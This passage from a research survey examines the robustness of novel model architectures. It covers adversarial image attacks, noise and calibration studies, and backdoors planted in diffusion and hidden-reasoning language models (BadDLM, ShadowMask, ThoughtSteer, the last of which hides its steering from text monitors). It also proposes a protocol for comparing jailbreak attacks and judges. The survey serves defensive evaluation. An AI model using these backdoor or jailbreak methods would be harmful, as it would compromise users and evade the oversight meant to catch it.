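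$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert b(x+\delta)-b(x)\rVert^2$$

where $b(x)$ is the backbone's output for image $x$. A second control should train a simple classifier on the same frozen features and attack that, so that the attacker can also use the correct labels. If either control fools the CTM about as often as the full attack, synchronisation offers little protection. If the CTM resists the controls but not the full attack, the weakness probably lies in the ticks.

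To find out whether an attack uses the directions that grow, the tester can compare how far it moves the neurons' state with how far it moves the features:

$$R^t = \frac{\lVert z^t(x+\delta)-z^t(x)\rVert}{\lVert b(x+\delta)-b(x)\rVert}$$

A much higher ratio for the attack than for random noise of the same size would suggest that it does.

#### A sweep over ticks

The number of ticks may change the result, as the number of loops may in a looped model. The tester should build separate attacks for several tick counts, such as 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50, and run each attack at all five settings. Another attack should target early stopping by seeking a wrong answer with a certainty of at least 0.8. The model reaches that certainty on most ImageNet images within ten ticks, so an attack that takes effect only at tick 50 would be too late if the operator stops early.

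#### Checks without the CTM's gradients

The tester should run Square Attack and transfer images from a conventional ResNet, then start the white-box attack from the transferred images, as suggested for OPL. The tester should also raise the limit well beyond 8/255 to check for the usual signs of a weak attack. An image should count as safe only if the CTM classifies it correctly under every attack.

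## How reliable are the new models under ordinary noise and poisoned training?

Diffusion language models are not reliably better than autoregressive models at handling typing errors, and their confidence scores are often far too high. An attacker who controls training can plant hidden behaviour that appears more than 90% of the time when the attacker triggers it. Defences adapted from autoregressive models mostly fail to detect it, but a defence designed for diffusion models caught nearly all the published attacks it was tested on.

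### Typing errors and missing words

Yadav and colleagues tested ordinary noise on the same two pairs of models as in their gradient attacks, LLaDA with Llama-3 and Dream with Qwen2.5. The models answered trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). The researchers added five kinds of character errors, such as swapped letters, at four rates, and four kinds of word errors, such as missing words, at three rates. Each of the 32 resulting conditions had 200 questions.

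They measured the damage with a degradation index, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{index} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

On GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy fell from 62.5% to an average of 43.4%. The index is therefore 19.1 / 62.5, or about 0.306. The table's last column gives the share of conditions in which the diffusion model had the lower index.

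| Task and pair | Diffusion model's accuracy | Index | Partner's accuracy | Index | Diffusion model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaDA and Llama-3 | 18.5% → 12.8% | 0.319 | 54.5% → 32.3% | 0.408 | 88% |
| GSM8K, LLaDA and Llama-3 | 62.5% → 43.4% | 0.306 | 46.0% → 24.5% | 0.470 | 91% |
| ARC, LLaDA and Llama-3 | 86.0% → 64.3% | 0.252 | 84.0% → 54.2% | 0.354 | 88% |
| TriviaQA, Dream and Qwen2.5 | 22.0% → 14.4% | 0.345 | 40.0% → 26.7% | 0.333 | 41% |
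| GSM8K, Dream and Qwen2.5 | 19.0% → 12.1% | 0.374 | 82.5% → 56.8% | 0.315 | 34% |
| ARC, Dream and Qwen2.5 | 81.5% → 64.9% | 0.204 | 90.0% → 72.0% | 0.200 | 47% |

A model can have a low (better) index and still have low accuracy. On TriviaQA, LLaDA has a better index than Llama-3, but Llama-3 answers two and a half times as many noisy questions correctly.

LLaDA degraded less than Llama-3 on all three tasks, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen2.5. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise depends on a model's weights and not on diffusion itself. The Dream result supports their conclusion because Dream and Qwen2.5 are the more closely matched pair. Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, whereas LLaDA and Llama-3 had entirely separate training.

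However, the table's figure of 19.0% for Dream's accuracy on GSM8K is probably wrong. Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured it at 79.8% in *BadDLM*, about four times as high. Yadav and colleagues themselves warn that Dream's default generation settings reduce accuracy on long answers by a factor of three to four, so the low figure may come from a run with those settings. GSM8K was also the only task on which Dream was significantly worse than Qwen2.5, so that difference is doubtful too.

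The size of LLaDA's lead also depends on where the errors fall. In the main test, errors could appear anywhere in the prompt, including the instructions. When the researchers altered only the question, using fewer kinds of noise and fewer questions, LLaDA's lead shrank from 0.164 to 0.039 on GSM8K but grew from 0.088 to 0.237 on TriviaQA.

### Do the models notice the errors?

To find out why accuracy falls, Yadav and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell corrupted tokens from clean ones using the models' hidden states (the vectors a network computes for each token) at 17 layers. At the best layer, the probe was right 93.8% to 98.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The diffusion and autoregressive models gave similar results.

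The paper's abstract and conclusion attribute the fault entirely to decoding, the stage at which the model turns its internal states into an answer. The experimental sections say only that the evidence is consistent with this, which is more accurate. A model's internal states may encode that a word is wrong without encoding what it should have been. For example, detecting that "Farce" is an error doesn't identify the intended word as "France". Typing errors also tend to split words into unusual tokens, so a probe might detect them from the input alone. Training the same probe on the raw input vectors would show how much the later layers add.

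Yadav and colleagues then had the diffusion models mask suspicious words in the prompt and fill them in again before answering. None of the five versions of this repair reliably helped. With keyboard errors on GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy was 49.5% without repair, 50.0% with the best version, and 42.5% with a version that used a spell-checker. The spell-checker flagged valid terms such as variable names, which the model then replaced.

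The researchers take the failure of these prompt repairs as further evidence of a fault in decoding. But a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, on which LLaDA scores 62.5%, so the test shows only that these repairs were poor. A better test would copy hidden states from a clean run into a noisy one, layer by layer, to see where accuracy recovers. The researchers leave that experiment to future work.

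### Confident wrong answers

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester groups answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one bin and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The table gives each model's average confidence on clean questions, followed by its ECE.

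| Task | LLaDA | Llama-3 | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 99.9%, 0.814 | 83.7%, 0.292 | 99.0%, 0.740 | 85.2%, 0.535 |
| GSM8K | 97.6%, 0.351 | 82.1%, 0.362 | 98.3%, 0.183 | 91.1%, 0.131 |
| ARC | 100.0%, 0.140 | 76.8%, 0.077 | 99.4%, 0.144 | 87.3%, 0.118 |

On TriviaQA, LLaDA's average confidence was 99.9%, but only 18.5% of its answers were correct, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.814. Llama-3's ECE was 0.292. More than two-thirds of the difference comes from LLaDA's lower accuracy, and the rest from its higher confidence. On GSM8K, LLaDA was more accurate than Llama-3 and had a slightly lower ECE.

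ECE can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. Dream's ECE of 0.183 on GSM8K therefore requires an accuracy of at least 80%, which is further evidence that the 19.0% in the first table is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Llama-3 was underconfident on ARC, with 76.8% confidence and 84.0% accuracy. The diffusion models' errors were mostly overconfidence, and noise made this worse. At the highest noise rate, their confidence stayed at 93% or more while their accuracy fell sharply, whereas the autoregressive models became less confident.

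#### Are the two confidence scores comparable?

Yadav and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities for both kinds of model, but the results are only partly comparable because the probabilities are based on different context. An autoregressive model computes each token's probability using only the text before it. For the diffusion models, the researchers ran the network once over the finished answer, so each token's probability could also depend on the tokens after it and even on the token itself.

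Suppose a model is unsure which city is the answer and wrongly picks San Francisco. An autoregressive model might give "San" a probability of 0.3 and then "Francisco" 0.99, for an overall confidence of about 0.54. A model that sees both words can give each 0.99, because each makes the other almost certain, so its overall confidence is 0.99 even though it was no surer of the city.

Yadav and colleagues also tried using each token's probability at the step when LLaDA kept it. This lowered LLaDA's average ECE over the three tasks only from 0.433 to 0.385, still about twice Llama-3's 0.187. However, these probabilities may also be inflated, because LLaDA keeps tokens when their probability is high. As with the CTM, the calibration result depends on when in the computation the tester reads the probabilities.

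Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, consider a diffusion model's probabilities unreliable as estimates of how likely it is to produce a whole response. A fairer comparison would sample several answers to each question from both kinds of model and use the share that agree as the confidence. That is slow, so Vazhentsev and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's intermediate drafts differ in meaning from its final answer:

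$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\tilde y_t, y)$$

Here $\tilde y_t$ is the draft at step $t$, $y$ is the final answer, and $D$ is the difference in meaning. A model whose drafts often differ in meaning from its final answer gets a high uncertainty score. The full method, which combines this signal with others, performs nearly as well as the best sampling methods with up to a hundred times less extra computation.

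#### Confidence barely follows difficulty

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) measured Dream's calibration using each token's probability when the model kept it. The expected calibration error was 0.10 on GSM8K, where accuracy was 76.2%, 0.46 on harder mathematics problems, where accuracy was 42.4%, and 0.66 on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, where accuracy was 18.9%. If the calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, Dream's average confidence was between 85% and 88% on all three tasks, regardless of difficulty.

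*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence also grew with difficulty in a group of models that included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the pattern may not be specific to diffusion.

The scores can still help rank answers. In four of the six comparisons by Yadav and colleagues, the diffusion model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than its partner's did. An operator could therefore use questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level, though these rates might differ for noisy input.

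Jiang and Park improve calibration during generation instead. At each step, they average the predictions of several slightly altered copies of the model and first fill the positions where the average is most certain. On a set of programming tasks, this reduced ECE from 0.29 to 0.16, while accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.7%. The method helped little on Sudoku, where Dream was already right 97.6% of the time.

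### Backdoors planted through masking

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In the attacks described here, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the altered version for others to download.

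The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to add training examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. This works less well on diffusion models, because random masking often fails to hide the few tokens that carry the behaviour, so the model gets less practice at producing them. BadDLM, the attack by Zhai and colleagues, masks those tokens more often in the poisoned examples. They prove that this is equivalent to giving more weight in the training loss to maskings that hide more of them.

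The table compares BadDLM with plain poisoning. In both cases, a tenth of the training examples were poisoned.

| Attacker's goal | LLaDA, plain | LLaDA, BadDLM | Dream, plain | Dream, BadDLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a brand | 38.5% | 91.2% | 45.1% | 94.1% |
| Write with hostility | 42.4% | 94.5% | 48.9% | 93.2% |
| Bypass safety training | 48.4% | 91.8% | 52.4% | 91.3% |
| Add malicious code | 52.4% | 94.8% | 53.8% | 90.5% |

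Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a user who checked only the model's ability would not notice a change. Poisoned preference training, a stronger method from work on autoregressive models, succeeded 64% to 76% of the time but lowered the knowledge score by about one percentage point.

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also attacks the masking process. Its method, ShadowMask, makes the trigger act as a second kind of mask, which the model learns to replace with the attacker's text. The attack succeeded every time on LLaDA, and the backdoored model answered 82.0% of ordinary questions well, compared with 85.3% after clean fine-tuning.

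Both attacks require control over how training masks the text, which someone who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset doesn't have. The results for plain poisoning are a better guide to that threat, and they are still high enough to be a problem.

#### Defences from autoregressive models

Older defences did poorly against both attacks. Zhai and colleagues tested BEEAR, which searches for changes to a model's internal state that bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist them. After nine passes through the training data, BadDLM still succeeded 81% to 85% of the time on LLaDA. After fifteen, it succeeded 58% to 70% of the time, but the model's general-knowledge score had fallen from about 65% to between 55% and 58%. These results came from a test that favoured the defender, who knew what behaviour to look for. Further training on clean data had a slight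 effect.

Cao and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered ShadowMask's success rate only from 100% to 94.9%, while the share of ordinary questions answered well fell from 82.8% to 66.4%.

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted seven older detectors and tested them on 40 models with BadDLM or ShadowMask backdoors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best detector caught 54.8% of inputs containing a trigger. This detector looks for tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so it also flags names and other rare but harmless words.

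#### A detector designed for diffusion

Their own detector, UNMASK, caught 99.3% at the same false-alarm rate. It uses the ability of a diffusion model to fill a gap anywhere in a text. For each token in the prompt, the detector masks that token and measures two things. One is how much the model's first predictions for the response change, which gives the token's influence. The other is how well the rest of the prompt predicts the token. The suspicion score combines them:

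$$\text{suspicion} = \text{influence} \times \frac{m}{m+c}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the token given the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is its probability when the whole prompt is masked. If $m$ is 0.001 and the context raises the probability to 0.3, the fraction is about 0.003, so even an influential word gets a low score. If the context lowers the probability to 0.0001, the fraction is about 0.91. A trigger typically influences the response strongly and has little connection to the surrounding words.

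Once UNMASK has found the trigger, the defender trains the model to respond to prompts containing the trigger as if it weren't there. This lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1% and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection by limiting the trigger's influence on the first predictions. In the one setting they tried, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. Ordinary words used as triggers at the start of the prompt didn't escape detection either. A trigger based on writing style would be a harder test, because masking one token at a time wouldn't remove it.

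### Backdoors in hidden reasoning

Some language models reason in continuous hidden states instead of writing out intermediate steps. They feed an internal vector back in as the next input several times before answering, much as a looped model does. A monitor that reads the model's text therefore has no reasoning to inspect.

Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, planted backdoors in two such designs. The attack, ThoughtSteer, trains the input vector of one trigger word together with the rest of the model, so that the word steers the hidden reasoning towards a wrong answer. On GSM8K, adding the trigger to questions that a three-billion-parameter model normally answers correctly produced the attacker's answer 99.7% of the time. The model's accuracy without the trigger was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% before the attack.

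Parekh tried five defences on a much smaller model with 124 million parameters, including pruning neurons and looking for clusters in the hidden states. None reduced the attack's success without a large loss of accuracy. The backdoor also remained after 25 passes of clean training at standard learning rates. But clean training at a higher learning rate with strong regularisation removed it completely, and accuracy on the model's simple logic task stayed at 100%. Whether this works on larger models and harder tasks is unknown.

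A linear probe separated triggered inputs from clean ones perfectly, but it needed labelled examples of both, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger won't have. Without such examples, detection was no better than chance. Parekh also proves that every successful backdoor of this kind leaves a detectable trace, but the proof shows only that a line can separate at least one triggered state from one clean state. This is true of any two different points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

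The most practical check Parekh proposes doesn't require running the model. The attack permanently changes the trigger word's input vector, so a defender can look for a word whose vector is unusual or differs from its original value. Parekh measures the change but gives no detection rate, and an attacker who knew about the check could try to keep the change small.

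## How can robustness be compared fairly across architectures?

A fair comparison changes the architecture and keeps everything else the same, including the training, the attacker and the way of counting successes. None of the studies of new language models described so far does all of this. The remaining differences, especially in safety training and choice of judge, are often large enough to explain a gap that looks like an effect of architecture.

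### What can pass for an effect of architecture

#### Safety training

MMaDA and LLaDA-Instruct both generate text by masked denoising, but in tests by Yamabe and Sakuma, MMaDA complied with 79.7% of plain harmful requests and LLaDA-Instruct with 2.0%. Training alone can produce a gap of that size, since the same MMaDA model complied with only 2.0% after reinforcement learning that rewarded safe and useful answers.

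Training can also weaken safety by accident. When Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-Instruct on safe examples only, its attack success rate rose from 14.6% to 44.0% in their simplest test, which involves no optimised attack. On Dream, the rate rose from 0.2% to 31.5%. Two differently trained copies of one model can therefore differ more in safety than two models with different architectures.

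#### Inherited weights

In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) found that Dream's refusal mechanism largely overlaps with that of its autoregressive ancestor, Qwen2.5. Jeung and colleagues attacked two diffusion models and two autoregressive ones with HarmBench requests, and their results suggest that Dream also inherited some of its resistance to jailbreaks from Qwen2.5.

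| Model | Type | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | autoregressive | 11.9% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Dream-Instruct | diffusion, from Qwen2.5 | 11.0% | 41.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | autoregressive | 42.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| LLaDA-Instruct | diffusion, from scratch | 77.5% | 56.5% | 69.6% |

Under PAIR, Dream and Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model it was adapted from, differ by one percentage point, while Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, both autoregressive, differ by 31. A researcher who compared Dream with Llama-3.1 would conclude that diffusion protects against PAIR, but one who compared LLaDA with Qwen2.5 would conclude that diffusion makes models more vulnerable to it.

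The fixed opening is the only attack in the table that works clearly better on Dream than on Qwen2.5. The gap is 16.5 points, with a margin of error of about 11 for 160 requests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Diffusion may be the cause, but Dream also had further training after its developers copied the weights.

#### Requests, budgets and settings

The measured refusal rate depends on the set of requests, even without an attack. Wen and colleagues used the same keyword rule to detect refusal phrases in LLaDA-Instruct's answers on two benchmarks. They found no such phrase in 49.8% of the answers to plain HarmBench requests, but found one in every answer on JailbreakBench.

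Attacks with the same name can also have different budgets. Jeung and colleagues ran PAIR with five parallel conversations of three rounds each, or at most 15 candidate prompts per request. A PAIR result means little without these numbers, because a larger budget gives the attacker more chances.

Run-time settings can lower attack success rates by stopping a model from producing useful output. When Jeung and colleagues switched Dream from left-to-right to right-to-left generation, PAIR's success rate fell from 19.4% to 0.6% and ReNeLLM's from 49.4% to zero. Dream was mostly producing end-of-response markers, and they suspect that the weights inherited from Qwen2.5 make backward generation unstable. LLaDA did not show this collapse, so testing both models in right-to-left order would have produced a large difference in attack success that did not reflect a difference in robustness.

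### One attack, one model, two success rates

Results for DIJA, an attack that has the model fill the gaps in a harmful draft, show how much the test procedure can matter. On LLaDA-Instruct with HarmBench requests, Wen and colleagues report an ASR of 60.0%, while Jeung and colleagues report 82.9%. Gan and colleagues also give 60.0%, but this figure, like most of their HarmBench results, probably repeats Wen and colleagues' measurement.

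The percentages from Wen and colleagues are consistent with a set of 400 requests, whereas Jeung and colleagues used only the first 160. If the tests were otherwise identical, Wen and colleagues' 60% success rate would mean 240 successes, about 133 of them from the first 160 requests. The other 240 requests would have produced about 107 successes, a rate of 45%. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which a small model may attempt but fail to carry out. If these requests are more common later in the list, the choice of requests could explain the whole gap.

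The judge could also explain the difference. Wen and colleagues measured a 60.0% success rate with HarmBench's own classifier and 98.0% for the same attack with the keyword rule, so a judge of intermediate strictness could have given 82.9%. This explanation is hard to check because Jeung and colleagues don't name the judge in the appendix describing their harmfulness tests.

The order in which tokens are generated probably matters less. DIJA's success rate on LLaDA-Instruct stayed between 76.9% and 84.4% across five different generation orders. Response length may matter more. Jeung and colleagues, who kept the most confident tokens first and averaged over three random seeds, allowed 512 tokens per response because that length consistently gave high success rates. DIJA's success also depends on the size of each gap. Wen and colleagues found that the attack worked poorly with 10 masked tokens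 per gap and often became less effective again with 50.

The attacker's choice of helper model has a smaller effect. DIJA uses a language model to write the drafts, and replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B lowered the rate from 60.0% to 55.5%.

If both teams kept LLaDA's responses, they could settle most of this without rerunning the model. They would score both sets with HarmBench's classifier and compare only the 160 requests they have in common.

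#### Judges differ in more than strictness

On JailbreakBench, three papers report DIJA results for LLaDA-Instruct and results for plain requests to MMaDA, each with a different judge.

| Paper | Judge | DIJA on LLaDA-Instruct | Plain requests to MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-3-70B | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Gan and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 79.7% |

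The values in the last column span 47 points, even though they involve no attack whose settings could vary. Generation settings may explain part of this range.

Which judge gives the higher rate also changes between the columns. Llama-3-70B gives a higher rate than Llama Guard 4 for DIJA but a much lower one for plain requests. If this reversal is due to the judges, no single conversion factor can make their results comparable, because their disagreement depends on the kind of answer being judged.

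### When the judge changes the ranking

A judge that is too strict or too lenient harms a comparison mainly when it changes the order of the models, as happened in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Niloy and Rahaman gave seven autoregressive models the same 250 prompts and scored every response with two judges. One was a rule that looked for refusal phrases and counted very short responses as refusals. The other was a language model, Phi-4-14B, which labelled each response as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

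| Model | Rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks as the most vulnerable of the seven models under the rule, but as the second safest under the language model's labels, or the safest if only fully harmful answers count.

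Much of the disagreement arises because the rule recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones. It therefore counted at least 49 refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and 31 by Llama-3.2-3B as successful attacks. Subtracting them lowers the attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.6% to 27.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. The three most vulnerable models are then the same under both judges. The rank correlation between the judges, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, rises from 0.38 to 0.82.

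The language model's labels aren't a reliable standard either. Phi-4 judged its own responses as well as the other models', using only the first 500 characters of each. Most of its positive labels were "partly harmful". Counting only fully harmful answers lowers the overall rate from 29.1% to 2.6% and moves Phi-4 from fifth most vulnerable to second, although its 2.8% rate represents just seven responses. A preliminary check by a non-expert reader found much less harm than Phi-4 did, and Niloy and Rahaman call their main result provisional for this reason.

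These were all autoregressive models. Judges may do even worse on new architectures, which more often produce broken text.

### A protocol

The following steps would remove most of these problems. Published studies have taken nearly all of them individually, but none has combined them to compare architectures.

#### 1. State what the attacker controls

The tester should specify whether the attacker can change the prompt, the response, the run-time settings or the weights. If the attacker can change the response, the tester should also state how many tokens the attacker can fix and where. In a test by Gan and colleagues, LLaDA-Instruct completed partly masked harmful responses 97.75% of the time when 70% of the tokens were visible and 85.5% of the time when 10% were. In another test, with 20% of the tokens visible, changing only their arrangement changed the success rate by 58 percentage points.

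The only drawback of specifying an attacker's access is that it narrows the claims a study can make. Yamabe and Sakuma do this well, reporting attackers who can interfere with denoising separately from those who can only write a prompt. Xu and colleagues are equally clear, ruling out access to training data, fine-tuning and prewritten responses. When comparing a diffusion model with an autoregressive one, the fairest response attack gives both a prewritten opening of the same length, since both can accept one.

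#### 2. Match the models

The cleanest comparison is to train two models of the same size on the same data, one for each architecture, and then give both the same safety training. Few groups outside large companies could afford this for models with billions of parameters, but it is feasible for small image classifiers. "Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons" came close to this by comparing its oscillator network, AKOrN, with a control network that had no oscillators. Much of the apparent robustness advantage of vision Transformers over convolutional networks also disappeared when the models were matched.

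Comparing a converted model with its ancestor takes far less compute, because the weights of pairs such as Dream and Qwen2.5 are public. The paired study of typing errors used this design, and its results for Dream and Qwen2.5 were much closer to each other than those for LLaDA and Llama-3. The weakness is that conversion involves extra training. A good control would train the ancestor on the same extra data without changing how it generates text, but this would take about as much compute as the conversion.

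Researchers could also run the same jailbreaks on DiffusionGemma in its diffusion and left-to-right modes, which would isolate the effect of the generation process. This comparison couldn't show how training for diffusion affects safety, because the model has had that training in both modes.

Safety training is the hardest part to match across architectures. To match it more closely, Jeung and colleagues adapted A2D, their method of training a model to end harmful responses, to the autoregressive models Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. The fixed-opening attack then never succeeded on either model, or on the diffusion model Dream with A2D, so most of that protection doesn't depend on diffusion. They describe the autoregressive version as preliminary, and its training loss differs from that of the diffusion version.

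#### 3. Write an attack for each family and equalise compute

Every architecture needs an attack that suits its computation, as the spread of GCG results on LLaDA-1.5 shows. The attacks should also have equal budgets. Total computation is a better measure of budget than the number of candidates, because one candidate requires a single pass through the network with First-Step GCG but 64 passes with the sampled version.

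Yamabe and Sakuma report running time along with success rates, which makes the compute required easy to estimate. First-Step GCG needs about 20 hours for all of JailbreakBench on LLaDA-Instruct, and a search as large as a standard GCG run would need about 160 hours.

A single budget can still favour one family, since the attack on one may improve quickly and then stall while the attack on the other improves slowly. The tester should plot attack success against computation for both. If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final success rate depends on the budget as much as on the model. The studies of GCG on diffusion models don't include such curves for both a diffusion model and a matched autoregressive model.

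Equal budgets matter less to researchers who, like Nasr and colleagues, ask only whether an attack is possible at all.

#### 4. Sweep the run-time settings

A tester should run a diffusion model with several numbers of denoising steps, a looped model with several numbers of loops, and a synchronising network with several numbers of ticks. The tester should also vary response length and generation order. The headline figure should be the worst result among the settings an operator might use.

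Running existing prompts at more settings takes fairly little extra compute. Generating a response with 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps takes 240 passes in total, less than twice as many as 128 steps alone. Running one, two, three and four loops takes two and a half times as much compute as four loops alone. Building a new attack for every setting takes more compute. The study of jailbreaks on the looped model Ouro built attacks for four depths and tested each attack at all four. Jeung and colleagues tested three attacks with five generation orders.

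Reporting the worst of several noisy results introduces a small bias. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at each of five settings, and the tester uses 100 requests per setting. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five measured rates will be about 56% on average. The tester can avoid this bias by using half of the requests to find the worst setting and the other half to measure the success rate there.

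#### 5. Sample repeatedly

Many models give a different answer each time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer on 10% of tries, at least one of ten tries will succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Testers should report the attack success rate both per try and after a fixed number of tries, using the same number for every architecture. Models that always give the same answer to the same prompt need only one run, but when they are compared with models that sample at random, repeated tries give the random ones more chances to fail.

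Yamabe and Sakuma ran their main tests three times, as did Jeung and colleagues. Niloy and Rahaman sampled one response per prompt without fixing the random seed. Sampling ten responses per prompt takes ten times as much compute for generation, but the attacker only has to optimise the prompt once.

#### 6. Check the judge by hand

People should read a random sample of the responses that the judge called harmful and a random sample of the others, for every model separately. If the judge reports a success rate of $m$, the corrected rate is

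$$p = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of "harmful" verdicts that the readers confirm and $b$ is the share of "harmless" verdicts that they overturn.

Suppose the judge labels 40% of responses from each of two models "harmful", and the readers overturn 5% of its "harmless" verdicts on both. On the first model, they confirm 90% of the "harmful" verdicts, so the corrected rate is 39%. The second model often produces text that sounds compliant but makes no sense, and the readers confirm only half of the "harmful" verdicts, so its corrected rate is 23%. Validating the judge on the first model alone would have hidden this difference.

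Two readers who each spend two minutes on each of 200 responses need about 13 hours in total per model, and they have to read harmful material. Even so, this takes much less effort than the attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked successful attacks by hand, which can find false successes but not missed ones. Wen and colleagues had humans validate GPT-4o's harmfulness score, but their 60% figure comes from a classifier's verdict, which is a separate measure.

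#### 7. Report intervals and capability

A result can be imprecise even if it varies little between runs. In tests by Yamabe and Sakuma, DIJA succeeded on 92.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 0.0 over three runs. But the tests used only 100 requests, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from about 85% to 96%.

Using the same requests for both models helps. Suppose an attack succeeds on 56 of 100 requests with one model and 44 with the other. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, the difference of 12 points would have a margin of about 14 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the requests were the same, and that 20 succeeded only on the first model and 8 only on the second. For two success rates measured on the same $n$ requests, the margin is

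$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of requests that succeeded on only one of the models. Here this gives about 10 points, so the difference is probably real. The calculation costs nothing, but it requires the result for each request, which papers rarely print.

Testers should measure capability at the same settings as safety. Otherwise a model that can no longer write a useful answer looks robust, as Dream did when it wrote from right to left. They should report accuracy on ordinary tasks, the share of broken answers and the refusal rate on harmless requests. Yamabe and Sakuma used eleven capability benchmarks, and Jeung and colleagues used ten, plus two over-refusal tests.

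### Which attacks carry over

The table summarizes how existing attacks perform on each family. "Unchanged" means the attack works as originally written, although its success may vary by model. "Needs adaptation" means the original version misses, or may miss, much of the weakness. "Untested" means none of the studies described so far reports a result.

| Attack | Diffusion language models | State-space models | Looped models | Synchronising networks |
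|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts (PAIR, ReNeLLM) | Unchanged | Untested | Unchanged (PAIR only) | Not applicable |
| GCG | Needs adaptation | Untested | Unchanged, up to four loops | Not applicable |
| Fixed opening of the response | Unchanged | Untested | Untested | Not applicable |
| Prompt injection | Untested | Unchanged (hybrid only) | Untested | Not applicable |
| PGD on images | Untested | Unchanged | Unchanged (robot controller) | Needs adaptation (AKOrN); untested (Continuous Thought Machine) |
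| Poisoned training | Needs adaptation | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The attacks that need adaptation need it for different reasons. On diffusion models, GCG needs a new loss, while poisoned training works unchanged but is much stronger with altered masking. For AKOrN, the evidence that the white-box attack needs adapting is indirect, since it comes from transferred images that did more damage than that attack.

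The untested language attacks on state-space models would be easy to run, but there is no matched pair of models that normally refuse harmful requests. Giving Mamba-2.8B and the Transformer Pythia-2.8B the same safety training would make most of that column testable.
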